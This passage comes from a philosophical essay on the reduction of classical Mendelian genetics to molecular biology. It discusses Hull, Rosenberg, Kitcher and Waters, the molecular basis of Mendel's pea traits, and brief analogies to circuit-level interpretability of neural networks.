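- two copies of the DNA sequence $\alpha$ produce one protein, and with it one phenotype,
- two copies of the sequence $\beta$ produce another protein and another phenotype, and
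- one copy of each produces the same protein and phenotype as two copies of $\alpha$.

The encyclopedia entry objects that this describes how one allele is dominant over one other allele, whereas a reduction of the theory must cover dominance in general. Schaffner could reply that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for any two sequences. The statement would then apply much more widely, but only because it no longer described a mechanism. It would amount to "the organism with one of each looks like the organism with two of the first", which is the classical definition with "sequence" in place of "allele".

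### Rosenberg on red eyes

Alexander Rosenberg gave the most rigorous version of the objection in *The Structure of Biological Science* (1985), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on molecular genetics. Classical geneticists identify a gene by its effect on a trait. From this, Rosenberg reasoned that if the relation between traits and stretches of DNA is hopelessly complicated, so is the relation between classical genes and stretches of DNA.

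Rosenberg's example was the ordinary red eye of the fruit fly. The color comes from a mixture of red and brown pigments, which the fly makes by separate pathways. Flies with the *scarlet* mutation lack the brown pigments, flies with *brown* lack the red ones, and flies with both mutations have white eyes. Waters, in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990), quotes Rosenberg's account of the genes at the start of these pathways. Some are redundant, so the fly makes the pigment even if they do not work. Some are interdependent, so blocking one stops another from yielding its product. Others are "ambiguous", meaning that they belong to pathways for several traits. The later steps have the same complications. Defining "the gene for red eye color" by the steps of the pathway or by the DNA where it begins would produce a description "too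 intricate to be of any practical explanatory upshot".

Waters answered that the Morgan school already knew about this complexity, so it cannot be what separates the two sciences. Rosenberg himself accepted that molecular biologists can explain particular cases, such as sickle-cell anemia. He denied only that they could do so systematically, on the grounds that the links are too complicated to manage. Rosenberg (1997), in *Reductionism Redux*, similarly describes the consensus as the view that no general statements "of manageable length" connect the two theories. What counts as manageable depends on who or what is using the description, since a computer can store one that no biologist could hold in mind. The objection is a good one against reduction as a tool for working scientists. It is less effective against Schaffner's claim that a derivation is possible in principle, though it does cast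 doubt on his prediction that scientists would eventually complete one.

### A trait's gene and genes in general

Hull and Rosenberg denied that a molecular description can pick out classical kinds such as "dominant allele" or "gene for red eyes". Kitcher denied something else, that any molecular predicate picks out *genes in general*. He was looking for a statement of the form

$$\forall x\,(x \text{ is a gene} \leftrightarrow Mx),$$

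where $M$ is a description in the language of molecular biology, and he considered the obvious candidates. Length will not do, because genes come in many sizes and for any size there are stretches of DNA that are not genes. Nor can one say that a gene is whatever lies between a start signal and a stop signal. A mutation might put extra signals in the middle of what geneticists would still count as one gene. More importantly, Kitcher counted some regulatory stretches as genes although cells never transcribe them, such as the site in the lactose operon where a protein attaches and blocks transcription.

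Neither claim implies the other, though people often conflate them. If biologists settled on a structural definition of "gene", they would still not know which genes affect eye color, or whether a short description covers them. Conversely, each trait might depend on exactly one sequence, even if those sequences shared no structural property that the rest of the DNA lacked. Polygeny and pleiotropy are therefore evidence for Rosenberg's claim but not for Kitcher's.

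The claims also threaten the reduction of different parts of classical genetics. To reduce statements about how genes affect traits, one needs links of the kind that Hull and Rosenberg thought unavailable. Mendel's second law, in its corrected form, is about how genes reach the gametes, so deriving it requires a molecular link only for the term "gene". Kitcher considered whether a one-way link, such as "every gene consists of DNA or RNA", would be enough. He thought not, because the reductionist would then need a law about how *all* stretches of DNA and RNA reach the gametes.

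This is a less serious obstacle than he suggests. Stretches of DNA on different pairs of chromosomes generally assort independently, whether or not they are genes, and geneticists routinely map variants that lie outside any gene. So a one-way link can work if $M$ is "a stretch of DNA at some place on a chromosome". But the law is then about chromosomes, so the chemistry of DNA again contributes little to the derivation.

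Individual classical genes can be matched to molecular ones much better than either claim might suggest. Baetu (2010) notes that Waters and the philosopher of biology Marcel Weber take the classical and molecular concepts of the gene to refer to overlapping stretches of chromosome. Baetu argues that these stretches coincide even more closely than Waters and Weber admit. If Baetu is right, biologists can usually say which stretch of DNA a classical geneticist had mapped, even without a definition that covers every gene.

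### A list as a bridge principle

If no single description fits, a reductionist could try listing them all. Kitcher grants that there will only ever be finitely many organisms on Earth, and so finitely many genes. In principle, one could describe the structure of each and join the descriptions with "or":

$$\forall x\,(x \text{ is a gene} \leftrightarrow M_1x \lor M_2x \lor \dots \lor M_nx).$$

This satisfies the letter of Nagel's connectability condition. Kitcher objects that laws also apply to cases that never arose. If one of Bridges's flies had carried a new mutation on another chromosome, that mutation would have assorted independently of *purple*. A list of actual genes omits the mutation, so a derivation from the list would not explain why the law would have held for it.

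Adding possible genes to the list makes it astronomically long, since there are $4^{1000}$, or about $10^{602}$, possible sequences of just 1,000 nucleotides. The more basic problem is deciding which sequences to include. Kitcher imagines the atoms of a fly's white-eye allele coming together by chance somewhere in space. He doubts that the result would be a fly gene, since geneticists identify genes partly by where the DNA came from. If he is right, no list of structures can be correct.

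A further defect of a list for "dominant" is that it could hardly explain the results of classical experiments, since it would just record them. To find out whether a new mutation belongs on the list, a geneticist would normally cross some flies and look at the hybrids.

The reductionist's best option is to list types of mechanism instead of individual sequences. The spare enzyme capacity explanation, for example, applies to any actual or possible gene for an enzyme, as long as $k$ is small enough. It probably accounts for a large share of recessive mutations, and geneticists can use it to predict dominance from biochemical measurements before crossing anything. A short list of such types would avoid the objection about possible genes.

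But it would not give a single molecular law. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point in general form, as the encyclopedia entry on reductionism explains. Suppose a higher-level law relates kinds $S$ and $T$, and each kind has several molecular forms. The lower level then has several separate laws, one for each way in which a form of $S$ brings about a form of $T$. Joining them with "or" produces a long sentence rather than a unified law. For dominance, we can realistically expect a handful of local reductions, each covering many genes, and Hull's argument does not exclude those.

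### Complicated relations and traceable effects

If Hull and Rosenberg are right about the facts, there are no simple general laws for inferring traits from molecular descriptions of genes. One cannot say that every allele with a certain chemical property is dominant, or that a certain sequence gives red eyes whatever the rest of the fly is like. The lack of such laws would defeat Schaffner's claim of a one-to-one correspondence. Hull blamed the model of reduction more than the biology. According to the encyclopedia entry, his view is compatible with a reduction of genetics in some sense other than Nagel's or Schaffner's.

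A gene's effects can still be traced when the relation is many–many. Geneticists can disable one gene, leave everything else as it was, and observe what changes. If the eyes lose their red pigment, the gene contributes to red eyes in flies of that kind, even if dozens of unidentified genes do too. A redundant gene is harder to detect, because disabling it alone changes nothing, but disabling its backup as well can reveal what it does. Rosenberg could describe the pathway to red eyes as branched, redundant and interdependent only because biologists had traced much of it.

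### The argument for features and behaviors

Hull and Rosenberg's argument has a close counterpart in neural network interpretability. The classical terms correspond to descriptions of behavior, such as "refuses a harmful request", and the molecular terms correspond to descriptions of features and circuits. A bridge principle would be a statement that a model refuses if and only if a certain feature is active.

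The counterpart of step 2 is that different circuits can produce the same behavior, either in different models or in one model on different prompts. The counterpart of step 3 is that one feature can contribute to different behaviors, depending on what else is active. If both hold widely, no simple general law relates features to behavior. The counterpart of Kitcher's claim is that no description in terms of weights and activations picks out features in general. Researchers could fail to define "feature" and still find the circuit behind a particular refusal, or the other way round.

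A list of which circuit was responsible for each refusal in a set of test prompts would have the same problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so the list would omit almost everything users might type. As with dominance, a few types of circuit that recur across prompts would be far more useful than a list of cases. Even if there were no such types, a researcher could still ablate one feature on one prompt and see whether the model stops refusing.

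## Kitcher on explaining Mendel's laws by chromosomes

The derivation of independent assortment from DNA contained hardly any chemistry, because the premises that mattered described how chromosomes move. Philip Kitcher based his main argument against reductionism on this fact in *1953 and All That* (1984). He argued that even a completed derivation from molecules would explain Mendel's second law less well than the account cell biologists already had. He also complained that critics of reduction had mostly said what molecular biology had not done for classical genetics, and he tried to say what it had done.

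### What a reductionist has to claim

According to Kitcher, even a loose version of Nagel's model commits reductionists about genetics to three claims:

- *Laws.* Classical genetics contains general laws about how genes pass from parents to offspring, and these can be the conclusions of derivations.
- *Links.* Bridge principles can connect terms such as "gene" and "dominant" with the vocabulary of molecular biology.
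- *Explanation.* Deriving the laws from molecular biology would explain why they hold.

He rejected all three. His case against the links is the argument that no molecular description picks out all genes and nothing else.

Kitcher accepted that Mendel's laws could be useful despite their exceptions, since many sciences use approximate laws. He objected that geneticists after Morgan had no use for the second law, even in its corrected form. They could work out which gametes to expect from the behavior of the chromosomes, and the same method covers genes on a single chromosome, organisms with one, two or more sets of chromosomes, and species that reproduce without sex. The corrected law states what the method gives in one easy case. It cannot help with linked genes such as purple and vestigial, although finding out how genes are arranged along a chromosome was a major problem of classical genetics.

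A reductionist could respond by trying to derive the principles of chromosome behavior instead of Mendel's law. Kitcher's argument about explanation is therefore the most important of the three. In it, he grants the reductionist both laws and links but denies that the derivation would explain anything better.

### Independent assortment at meiosis

Kitcher used cytology, the study of cells, to explain why genes on different pairs of chromosomes assort independently. At meiosis, each gamete gets one chromosome from each pair, and which one it gets from one pair does not affect which it gets from another. Genes are parts of chromosomes, so genes on different pairs also reach the gametes independently.

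The pairs separate independently because each lines up on the *spindle* without regard to the others. The spindle is a system of threads along which partner chromosomes move to opposite poles of the cell. Suppose that an animal inherited $A$ and $B$ from its mother and $a$ and $b$ from its father. If all the maternal chromosomes faced the same pole, half of the gametes would carry $AB$, half would carry $ab$, and none would carry $Ab$ or $aB$. Because the pairs line up independently, all four combinations are equally common. Explaining how the spindle forms probably does involve chemistry.

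Kitcher denied that joining these answers into one long derivation, from chemistry to Mendel's law, explains the law better than any one of the answers does. Something that explains a premise may be irrelevant to explaining the conclusion. The chemistry of the spindle helps to explain how chromosomes move. But someone who already knows that the chromosome pairs separate independently learns nothing more from it about why the genes do, and may lose sight of the relevant fact among the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "gory details" objection to reduction.

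Kitcher makes a similar point about birth records in *In Mendel's Mirror* (2003). In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot reported that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 successive years. If either sex were equally likely to outnumber the other in any year, the chance of this would be $(1/2)^{82}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-25}$. Kitcher imagines a "Mad Mechanist" who gives the molecular history of every conception and pregnancy and then adds up the boys and girls. This would explain every birth, but the 82-year pattern would still look like a coincidence.

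R. A. Fisher's evolutionary theory gives a better explanation. When one sex is scarcer among adults, a tendency to produce that sex leads to more grandchildren, so natural selection keeps the adult ratio close to one to one. Boys are more likely than girls to die before maturity, so more boys have to be born. In a large city, this surplus should show up nearly every year.

This comparison is a little unfair to reductionists about meiosis, who would describe a general molecular mechanism rather than trace the history of every gamete. To answer them, Kitcher needs a reason to think that even this general description leaves something out.

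### Pairing and separation

The reductionist can say that molecular detail only gets in the way because human minds are weak, and that a more powerful mind would see how the derivation explains the law. Kitcher replied that the derivation omits something whoever reads it. The cytological account explains the law by identifying meiosis as a *PS-process*, where "PS" stands for pairing and separation. His later definition has three parts:

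- The things involved come in pairs, and each part of one member corresponds to a part of the other.
- The members of a pair can swap corresponding parts during a single round of exchanges.
- The process then selects exactly one member of each pair. In meiosis, these are the chromosomes that go into a gamete.

Kitcher infers that small parts from different pairs, or from distant places on the same pair, are selected independently. Strictly speaking, this inference also requires that selection from one pair not influence selection from another. He had acknowledged in 1984 that the law could fail if some unusual mechanism linked particular pairs.

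Given that condition, the rest is probability theory. Take two parts that lie on the same pair, and suppose that swaps happen at random points, with an average of $m$ between the two parts. The selected member has a new combination whenever the number of swaps between them is odd, and the probability of this is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2m}\right).$$

An average of 0.12 swaps gives 10.7%, the recombination rate in Bridges's first cross, and an average of 2 gives 49%, which is nearly independent assortment. Geneticists have long used this formula for mapping. Kitcher remarks that genes might as well be made of Swiss cheese, and the formula supports his point because it doesn't depend on what chromosomes are made of.

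He then argued that PS-processes have nothing distinctive in common at the molecular level. Direct chemical bonds might hold the pairs together, or a crowd of helper molecules might do it. Electromagnetic forces, nuclear forces or gravity might pull them apart. The argument as a whole runs as follows:

1. The cytological account explains independent assortment by showing that meiosis is a PS-process and that any PS-process would give similar results.
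2. A molecular derivation can keep this explanation only if molecular biology can describe PS-processes as a kind.
3. Molecular biology cannot do so, because PS-processes share no molecular structure or force.
4. The molecular derivation therefore fails to explain what the cytological account explains.

None of these steps refers to human memory or intelligence, so Kitcher called the failure objective. A being that could track every molecule might well notice that chromosomes pair and separate, but it would then be using the cytologist's concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosenberg's early view, by contrast, was that molecular genetics would in principle give the best explanations, and that classical genetics gives only the best ones available to creatures like us.

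Step 2 depends on what an explanation is. Some philosophers think explaining a fact means deducing it from laws, others think it means citing the properties that made a causal difference, and others think it means fitting many facts into one pattern. Kitcher claimed that step 2 holds on all three views, though he spelled this out only for the first.

Step 3 is more doubtful. Kitcher saw that he could not establish it just by imagining PS-processes in a world without molecules. A reductionist needs a molecular description only of the PS-processes that consist of molecules, so for step 3 to hold, those processes must be too varied to share one. Gravity or nuclear forces could in principle drive PS-processes, but neither separates chromosomes in any known organism. Critics also reply that the molecular mechanism of meiosis is much the same from yeast to humans.

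### Classical genetics as a way of solving problems

Kitcher traced the failure of reductionism to the assumption that a theory is a set of laws. He described classical genetics instead as a *practice*, consisting mainly of a shared language, a body of accepted statements, a set of questions and some patterns of reasoning for answering them. Students of genetics learn how to tackle a cross they have not seen before, rather than how to prove theorems from a few axioms.

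The central questions, called *pedigree problems*, are why traits are distributed as they are in a family try or how they will be distributed in the next generation. To solve one, a geneticist proposes a hypothesis with four parts. The table below gives these parts for Bridges's first test cross, along with some of the discoveries that, according to Kitcher, changed what geneticists would allow in each part. One of these discoveries is epistasis, in which the effect of a gene difference depends on which variants are present at other genes.

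| Part of the hypothesis | Bridges's first test cross | Discoveries that widened the options |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loci and alleles | Two loci with two alleles each | Polygeny and pleiotropy |
| Effects of genotypes on traits | *pr* and *vg* are recessive | Incomplete dominance and epistasis |
| How genes sit on chromosomes and reach gametes | Both loci on chromosome II, with a recombination rate of 10.7% | Linkage, recombination and meiotic drive |
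| Genotypes of the individuals | Mothers with *pr+ vg+* and *pr vg*, fathers with *pr vg* twice | None listed |

The geneticist then calculates that, in another cross of this type, each of the two common classes should contain 44.6% of the offspring and each of the two rare classes 5.4%.

In *meiotic drive*, one chromosome of a pair gets into more than half of the gametes. Kitcher's example is the *t* allele in house mice. Males with one copy pass it to 95% of their sperm, contrary to Mendel's first law. Yet a geneticist can replace 0.5 with 0.95 and reason as before. This is good evidence that the method is more central to classical genetics than Mendel's laws are.

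Genetics may still have lawlike principles. Lorenzano and Díez, in *Scientific Explanation as Ampliative, Specialized Embedding*, point out that Kitcher's own patterns involve regularities that hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. The expected 44.6%, for instance, also applies to flies that nobody ever bred. They consider whether to call such regularities "laws" a question of terminology. If they are right, reductionists have something to derive, and Kitcher's case depends more on his argument about explanation.

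### What molecular biology added to the patterns

Kitcher distinguished three things that molecular biology did for classical genetics. One was to show that genes can copy themselves, which geneticists assume whenever they solve a pedigree problem. This had been a puzzle, because biologists took genes to be complicated molecules and knew of no molecule that could copy itself. Hermann Muller, a member of Morgan's school, deepened the puzzle by suggesting that mutant alleles were damaged molecules. Many mutant alleles came from flies exposed to X-rays, yet they were copied as faithfully as normal ones. Watson and Crick's model of DNA solved the problem, since a chain with an altered base can still serve as a template. The solution applies to all DNA, so it does not depend on knowing which stretches are genes.

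The explanation of gene replication looks like a small Nagelian reduction, because chemists can derive the copying of DNA from its structure. Kitcher stressed that the explanation removed a specific doubt geneticists already had, and that "genes can replicate" is too weak to count as a central law of the theory.

Molecular biology also made the concept of mutation more precise. Geneticists at first applied the term "mutant allele" to any piece of chromosome that produced an abnormal inherited trait. Bridges's work on the *Bar* locus in flies showed that the term covered both changes inside a gene and rearrangements of neighboring genes. Molecular biologists could define a change inside a gene as the insertion, deletion or substitution of nucleotides. Their definition also covers mutations with no visible effect, such as a substitution that leaves the protein unchanged because the old and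 new codons specify the same amino acid.

The remaining contribution concerns how genes act, and it comes closest to what reductionists wanted. Kitcher called a new theory an *explanatory extension* of an old one if it can derive a premise that the old theory's problem-solving patterns use. For example, a classical geneticist simply assumes that people with two copies of the sickle-cell allele get anemia. Molecular biologists can explain why:

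1. One changed nucleotide alters the sixth amino acid in one of the two kinds of chain that make up hemoglobin.
2. When the altered hemoglobin gives up its oxygen, its molecules join into long fibers.
3. The fibers make red blood cells rigid, and these cells can block narrow blood vessels.

In people with only one copy, normal hemoglobin delays the fibers, which is why the allele is recessive for the disease.

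Kitcher thought this example unusually favorable, because red blood cells contain little besides hemoglobin and one can ignore how the body develops. In a more typical case, a mutation changes the shape of cells in an embryo. Cells that would normally touch no longer do, so signaling molecules do not pass between them, other genes stay switched off, and a limb grows abnormally. The gap between the cells explains why those genes are inactive, so a higher-level fact explains a molecular one. Kitcher concluded that molecular genetics extends classical genetics only when combined with embryology, physiology and other sciences.

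He also held that explaining a premise of a classical explanation does not improve that explanation. This is not true of every cross. Geneticists often cross two mutant strains to test whether their recessive mutations affect the same gene. Normal offspring suggest that the mutations are in different genes, because each parent supplies a working copy of the gene that is faulty in the other. But suppose two genes code for enzymes that work only when joined together, and an animal with one faulty copy of each gene is abnormal. The test would then wrongly suggest that the mutations are in the same gene. Baetu, in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, uses an example of this kind to show that molecular data can correct a classical explanation.

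The importance of such corrections depends on what further breeding could show. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, mating the abnormal offspring with each other should give 5/16 normal animals, whereas the single-gene hypothesis predicts practically none, so breeding alone would reveal the mistake. If the genes are very close together, normal offspring would be rare, and molecular evidence would be far more useful. In either case, the correction changes the number of loci in the hypothesis but not the pattern of reasoning. Baetu therefore denies that these corrections amount to a reduction.

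### The same view applied to networks

Kitcher's argument about biology has a natural counterpart for neural networks. The string-closing model of Gao and colleagues chooses the right quotation mark because two neurons find and classify the opening mark and an attention head passes the result on. Any network that works this way will choose correctly, whatever its exact weights. On Kitcher's view, this account of the algorithm can be a complete explanation even though researchers know every weight, and listing the weights would not improve it.

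The weights would help answer other questions, such as why a particular neuron responds to quotation marks. Researchers also have to examine or intervene on the network to show that it uses this algorithm and not another with the same outputs. Similarly, cytologists had to observe chromosomes before they could explain Mendel's law by meiosis.

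## Waters's defense of a molecular explanation of inheritance

By 1990 philosophers were drawing conclusions about other sciences from the supposed failure to reduce genetics to molecular biology, and sometimes their conclusions were opposite. Waters opened *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive* with the examples of Patricia Churchland and Patricia Kitcher. Churchland expected neuroscience to eliminate today's psychology, as molecular biology had supposedly eliminated a central cause in classical genetics. Patricia Kitcher expected psychology to stay independent of lower-level sciences, as classical genetics supposedly had. Waters thought they were both wrong that the reduction of genetics had failed.

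Waters answered the two objections to reduction that had persuaded most philosophers. Hull and Rosenberg's "unconnectability" objection is that no usable statement links the terms of classical genetics to DNA. Philip Kitcher's "gory details" objection is that molecular facts would not improve the explanation of inheritance even if such links existed.

### What the Morgan school explained

Rosenberg's argument depends on a contrast between classical genes, which relate simply to traits, and molecular genes, which do not. Waters denied that this contrast exists. By 1915 Morgan and his students had found eye-color mutations at 25 loci in the fruit fly. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant wrote that red eyes require at least five genes and probably very many more, besides all the genes that keep the fly alive. He concluded that geneticists can "in no sense identify a given gene with the red color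 of the eye" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But he also pointed out that a single gene accounts for the difference between red and white eyes.

The two remarks are compatible because an eye color can depend on dozens of genes while the difference between two flies depends on one. In 1994 Waters stated the assumption behind this as the *difference principle*: a given difference in a gene has a uniform effect on the trait, as long as the other genes and the environment stay the same. Suppose that $P(g, G, E)$ is the trait of an organism with alleles $g$ at one locus, alleles $G$ at all the others, and environment $E$. If a geneticist has mapped $g_1$ and $g_2$ by their different effects in some context, then

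$$P(g_1, G, E) \neq P(g_2, G, E),$$

and the difference is the same each time that $G$ and $E$ are the same. The principle does not imply that it will be the same, or even that there will be one, if $G$ or $E$ changes.

Bridges needed only this to get from alleles to eye colors. Rosenberg asked for a molecular description of "the gene for red eye color", but on Sturtevant's view classical genetics has no such gene either. A reductionist who follows Waters only has to find the molecular difference between two alleles.

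### Mendel's peas at the level of DNA

Mendel crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded peas, and the hybrids produced 7,324 seeds, of which 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled. If seeds with two copies of a recessive allele $r$ are wrinkled and seeds with at least one copy of the dominant allele $R$ are round, segregation predicts 5,493 round seeds and 1,831 wrinkled ones.

In 1990 Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose paper Waters cites, traced the difference between $R$ and $r$ to about 800 extra nucleotides in $r$. The extra DNA resembles a transposon, a sequence that can move from place to place in the genome. It interrupts the gene for a starch-branching enzyme, with these effects:

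1. Seeds without the enzyme make less starch and contain more sugar.
2. The sugar draws in water, so the seeds swell as they grow.
3. When they dry out, they lose more of their volume than other seeds, and the surface wrinkles.

One working copy of the gene supplies enough enzyme for a round seed. To carry the classical explanation over to DNA, one can reason as follows:

1. In Mendel's plants, the difference between $R$ and $r$ caused the difference between round and wrinkled seeds.
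2. The difference between $R$ and $r$ is the absence or presence of the insertion.
3. Therefore, the insertion caused the difference between round and wrinkled seeds in those plants.

Premise 2 is a very modest bridge principle. It equates one difference with another, so it needs no molecular definition of "gene" or "dominant", and no list of everything else that a seed needs to become round. But it covers only one pair of alleles, and Hull could fairly say that thousands of such statements do not together link two theories. Waters answers that geneticists now make these identifications routinely.

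Biologists have nearly finished identifying the genes behind the seven traits Mendel studied. In *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel's pea genes*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) sequenced 697 pea lines and searched for DNA variants associated with each trait. They checked candidates by crossing plants and measuring gene expression. Researchers already knew the genes at four of the loci (*R*, *I*, *A* and *Le*), so the main findings concern the other three traits.

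| Trait | Locus | Difference in DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Round or wrinkled seeds | *R* | Insertion in a gene for a starch-branching enzyme |
| Yellow or green seeds | *I* | Insertion or deletion affecting a gene for an enzyme that breaks down chlorophyll |
| Purple or white flowers | *A* | Various mutations in a gene that controls pigment production |
| Tall or short plants | *Le* | One changed nucleotide in a gene for an enzyme that makes a growth hormone |
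| Green or yellow pods | *Gp* | Deletion of about 100,000 nucleotides next to the gene for chlorophyll synthase |
| Inflated or constricted pods | *P* or *V* | At *P*, a mutation that cuts a small protein short; at *V*, an insertion in front of a regulatory gene |
| Flowers along the stem or at its tip | *Fa* | Deletion of five nucleotides in a gene for a receptor protein, together with a variant at another locus |

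The flower-color locus allowed an unusually direct test. In a rare line, a second mutation in the same gene had restored the function of the most common white-flower allele.

Pod shape shows why the difference principle has to mention context. A stiff inner lining keeps a pea pod inflated, and two recessive alleles at either *P* or *V* are enough to remove the lining. So a difference at *P* affects pod shape in a plant with a working *V* allele, but should have little effect in a plant without one. Feng and colleagues cannot tell which of the two loci Mendel studied, and he may have used both. Mendel's reasoning holds either way, as long as only one locus varied within a given cross. For flower position, nobody has yet identified the gene at the second locus, but breeders can still keep that locus constant by using plants from a single pure line.

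### Meiosis and dominance

Kitcher claimed that pairing and separation vary too much at the molecular level, but Waters replied that the molecules involved in meiosis are remarkably similar from yeast to humans. If a good explanation covers many cases in a uniform way, as Kitcher believed, then a molecular account of meiosis is nearly as good as his chromosomal one.

Kitcher could have found a real example of such variety in the fruit fly. In females, partner chromosomes exchange stretches, and these exchanges help to hold most pairs together until they separate. Males have no such exchanges and rely on other proteins to hold the pairs together. Genes on different chromosomes assort independently in both sexes, so the same law has two partly different molecular explanations within one species, though this is much less variety than Kitcher's argument suggested.

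Waters thought dominance was a better example of variety. Classical geneticists treat all cases of complete dominance alike, whereas molecular biologists have found several mechanisms, such as spare enzyme capacity and faulty chains that ruin the protein they are assembled into. By Kitcher's standard, the classical treatment would be the better explanation because it is more uniform. Waters found this absurd, since it would rank a shallow explanation above a deeper one.

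Waters is right that the mechanisms are worth knowing, since they help biologists predict when an allele will stop being fully dominant. But Kitcher had already granted that molecular biology explains some of the premises in classical explanations. The ratio of round to wrinkled peas would be the same if $r$ were recessive for some other reason, so Kitcher can still deny that the mechanism helps to explain the ratio. Waters's example makes it harder to deny that the mechanism explains dominance, but it doesn't settle whether the mechanism helps to explain the ratio.

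### Genes for sequences

Waters's argument about differences does not require a molecular definition of "gene", but he offered one. Critics doubted that a coherent definition was possible. In 1992 Kitcher wrote that "a gene is whatever a competent biologist chooses to call a gene". The usual textbook definition, a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein chain, leaves out genes for RNA molecules that cells never translate. It is also ambiguous. Plant and animal cells cut some parts (*introns*) out of an RNA copy of the DNA and splice the remaining parts (*exons*) together before translation, and biologists only sometimes count introns as part of the gene.

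Waters's solution was to ask what the gene is a gene *for*. On his definition, a gene for linear sequence $l$ in product $p$ in cellular context $c$ is a nucleotide sequence $n$, normally in DNA, that cells can copy and that determines $l$ when they make $p$. One can write this as

$$\langle n,\, l,\, p,\, c \rangle .$$

As an invented example, suppose that cells transcribe a stretch of DNA 1,000 nucleotides long, with three exons of 300, 150 and 210 nucleotides and introns totalling 340. Muscle cells use all three exons, but liver cells leave out the middle one. For simplicity, suppose also that every nucleotide in an exon helps specify an amino acid.

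| Product $p$ | Context $c$ | Gene $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| RNA before splicing | Muscle or liver | All 1,000 nucleotides |
| Protein chain of 220 amino acids | Muscle | 660 nucleotides, in three pieces |
| Protein chain of 170 amino acids | Liver | 510 nucleotides, in two pieces |

The question of how long a gene is makes sense only once one names a product and a type of cell, and then it has an exact answer. The definition also covers genes for RNA that cells never translate, because the product can be an RNA molecule. Waters later conceded that dividing the genome into genes in this way gives "a complicated mess", but he considered this acceptable because biologists can use the same concept for many different molecules.

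Waters's molecular gene differs from the classical gene in what it includes. The classical concept covers regulatory stretches, such as the site in the lactose operon, if mutations there alter a trait, while his molecular concept excludes them. He connected the two by saying that a difference in a classical gene is a difference in DNA that affects how cells transcribe a molecular gene. Baetu (2010), in *The Referential Convergence of Gene Concepts Based on Classical and Molecular Analyses*, objects that the two concepts could then overlap in only a single nucleotide of a unit thousands of nucleotides long. That seems too little to explain why geneticists move so confidently between them. Baetu thinks that breeders can identify longer stretches by crossing mutants to see whether one strain supplies what the other lacks.

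Yellow pods in peas support part of Waters's position and part of Baetu's. The deletion that causes them leaves the chlorophyll synthase gene intact, and the enzyme's amino acid sequence does not change. But cells join RNA from a damaged neighboring gene to RNA from the synthase gene, and the amount of normal synthase RNA in the pods falls to about 6% of its usual level. The DNA difference lies outside the sequence that determines the enzyme, as Waters would expect. Feng and colleagues then crossed yellow-podded plants with plants that had one broken copy of the synthase gene. If the yellow-pod mutation affected some other gene, all the offspring should have had green pods. Ten of the 16 had yellow pods, and only those ten had inherited the broken copy. The cross thus identified the correct molecular gene, as Baetu would expect.

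### From reduction to retooling

Waters (2008), in *Beyond Theoretical Reduction and Layer-Cake Antireduction*, rejected an assumption that he thought reductionists and their critics shared. Both pictured biology as a stack of theories, like the layers of a cake, and argued over whether the bottom layer explains the one above. In his view, biology was transformed by research methods that DNA made more powerful, a change he called *retooling*.

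The methods belong to what he called the *genetic approach*, which *Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* summarizes in three steps. Researchers find or produce mutants that differ in some process, analyze them genetically, and then recombine the mutations to learn more about the process. Waters's examples include processes other than the inheritance of traits, such as the growth of nerve fibers in worms. Morgan's students already worked this way. Their successors could also cut and splice DNA, change a chosen gene and put it back into a living cell, or block a gene's RNA.

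Geneticists could use classical methods to study molecules because the order of mutations on a genetic map matches their order along the DNA. In 1964 Charles Yanofsky and colleagues showed that the map of one bacterial gene also matches the sequence of amino acids in its protein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the match between map and molecule an "investigative bridge principle". This principle helps geneticists design experiments and interpret the results, whereas Nagel's bridge principles are for deriving laws.

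*Has Classical Gene Position Been Practically Reduced?* accepts much of this but finds a kind of reduction in laboratory practice. A gene's classical position is a region of a chromosome, often a band visible under a microscope, while its molecular position is a range of numbered nucleotides. For decades geneticists used both. To find the DNA behind white eyes in the fruit fly, for example, they started from a known region of the X chromosome. Later they could use molecular markers, recognizable variants in the DNA, instead. The paper calls an older concept *practically reduced* once researchers can get the same results without it.

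The pea study partly meets that standard. Feng and colleagues could locate genes by nucleotide number, without chromosome bands, but they still needed crosses to show they had found the right ones.

### One science or two

Vance, in *Heroic Antireductionism and Genetics* (1996), objects that reductionists must assume molecular genetics is independent of classical genetics, an assumption nobody has argued for. He also blames other antireductionists for granting it. In his view, there is one science of genetics, and it still depends on breeding experiments. The cross with yellow-podded peas is a good example, since sequencing alone had not proved the role of the synthase gene.

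The objection is a good argument against the idea of two separate sciences, which Waters had also given up by 2008. It is less effective against reduction. Physicists can use thermometers to test the kinetic theory of gases without casting doubt on its explanation of temperature. Likewise, geneticists may need to cross plants to discover what makes pods yellow, even if their final explanation is entirely molecular.

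One can also accuse Waters of changing what "reduction" means. Kitcher had already insisted that molecular biology would not count as reducing classical genetics even after considerable tinkering with the concept. The charge is correct if reduction means Nagel's derivation. The wrinkled-pea case does not derive the law of segregation from chemistry, and the difference principle does not follow from the basic theory of molecular genetics, which only goes as far as proteins. But Rosenberg had drawn the stronger conclusion that the links are too complex for any systematic molecular explanation of classical genetics, and the pea genes are evidence against that. Waters's case is therefore best read as a defense of explanatory reduction, limited to differences between organisms, that does not refute the arguments against theory reduction.

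Waters later stressed how little genes explain. In 2018 he argued that differences in gene sequence account only for differences in the sequences of other molecules, such as RNA and proteins. Genes can explain these differences because they are what actually varies, which makes them what he calls *actual difference makers*. Such explanations leave out the many other things a cell needs to make a protein and the timing of the process. He called what remains unexplained a "vast explanatory void". Even for pod color, Feng and colleagues say that the detailed mechanism by which the deletion disrupts chlorophyll production is still unknown.

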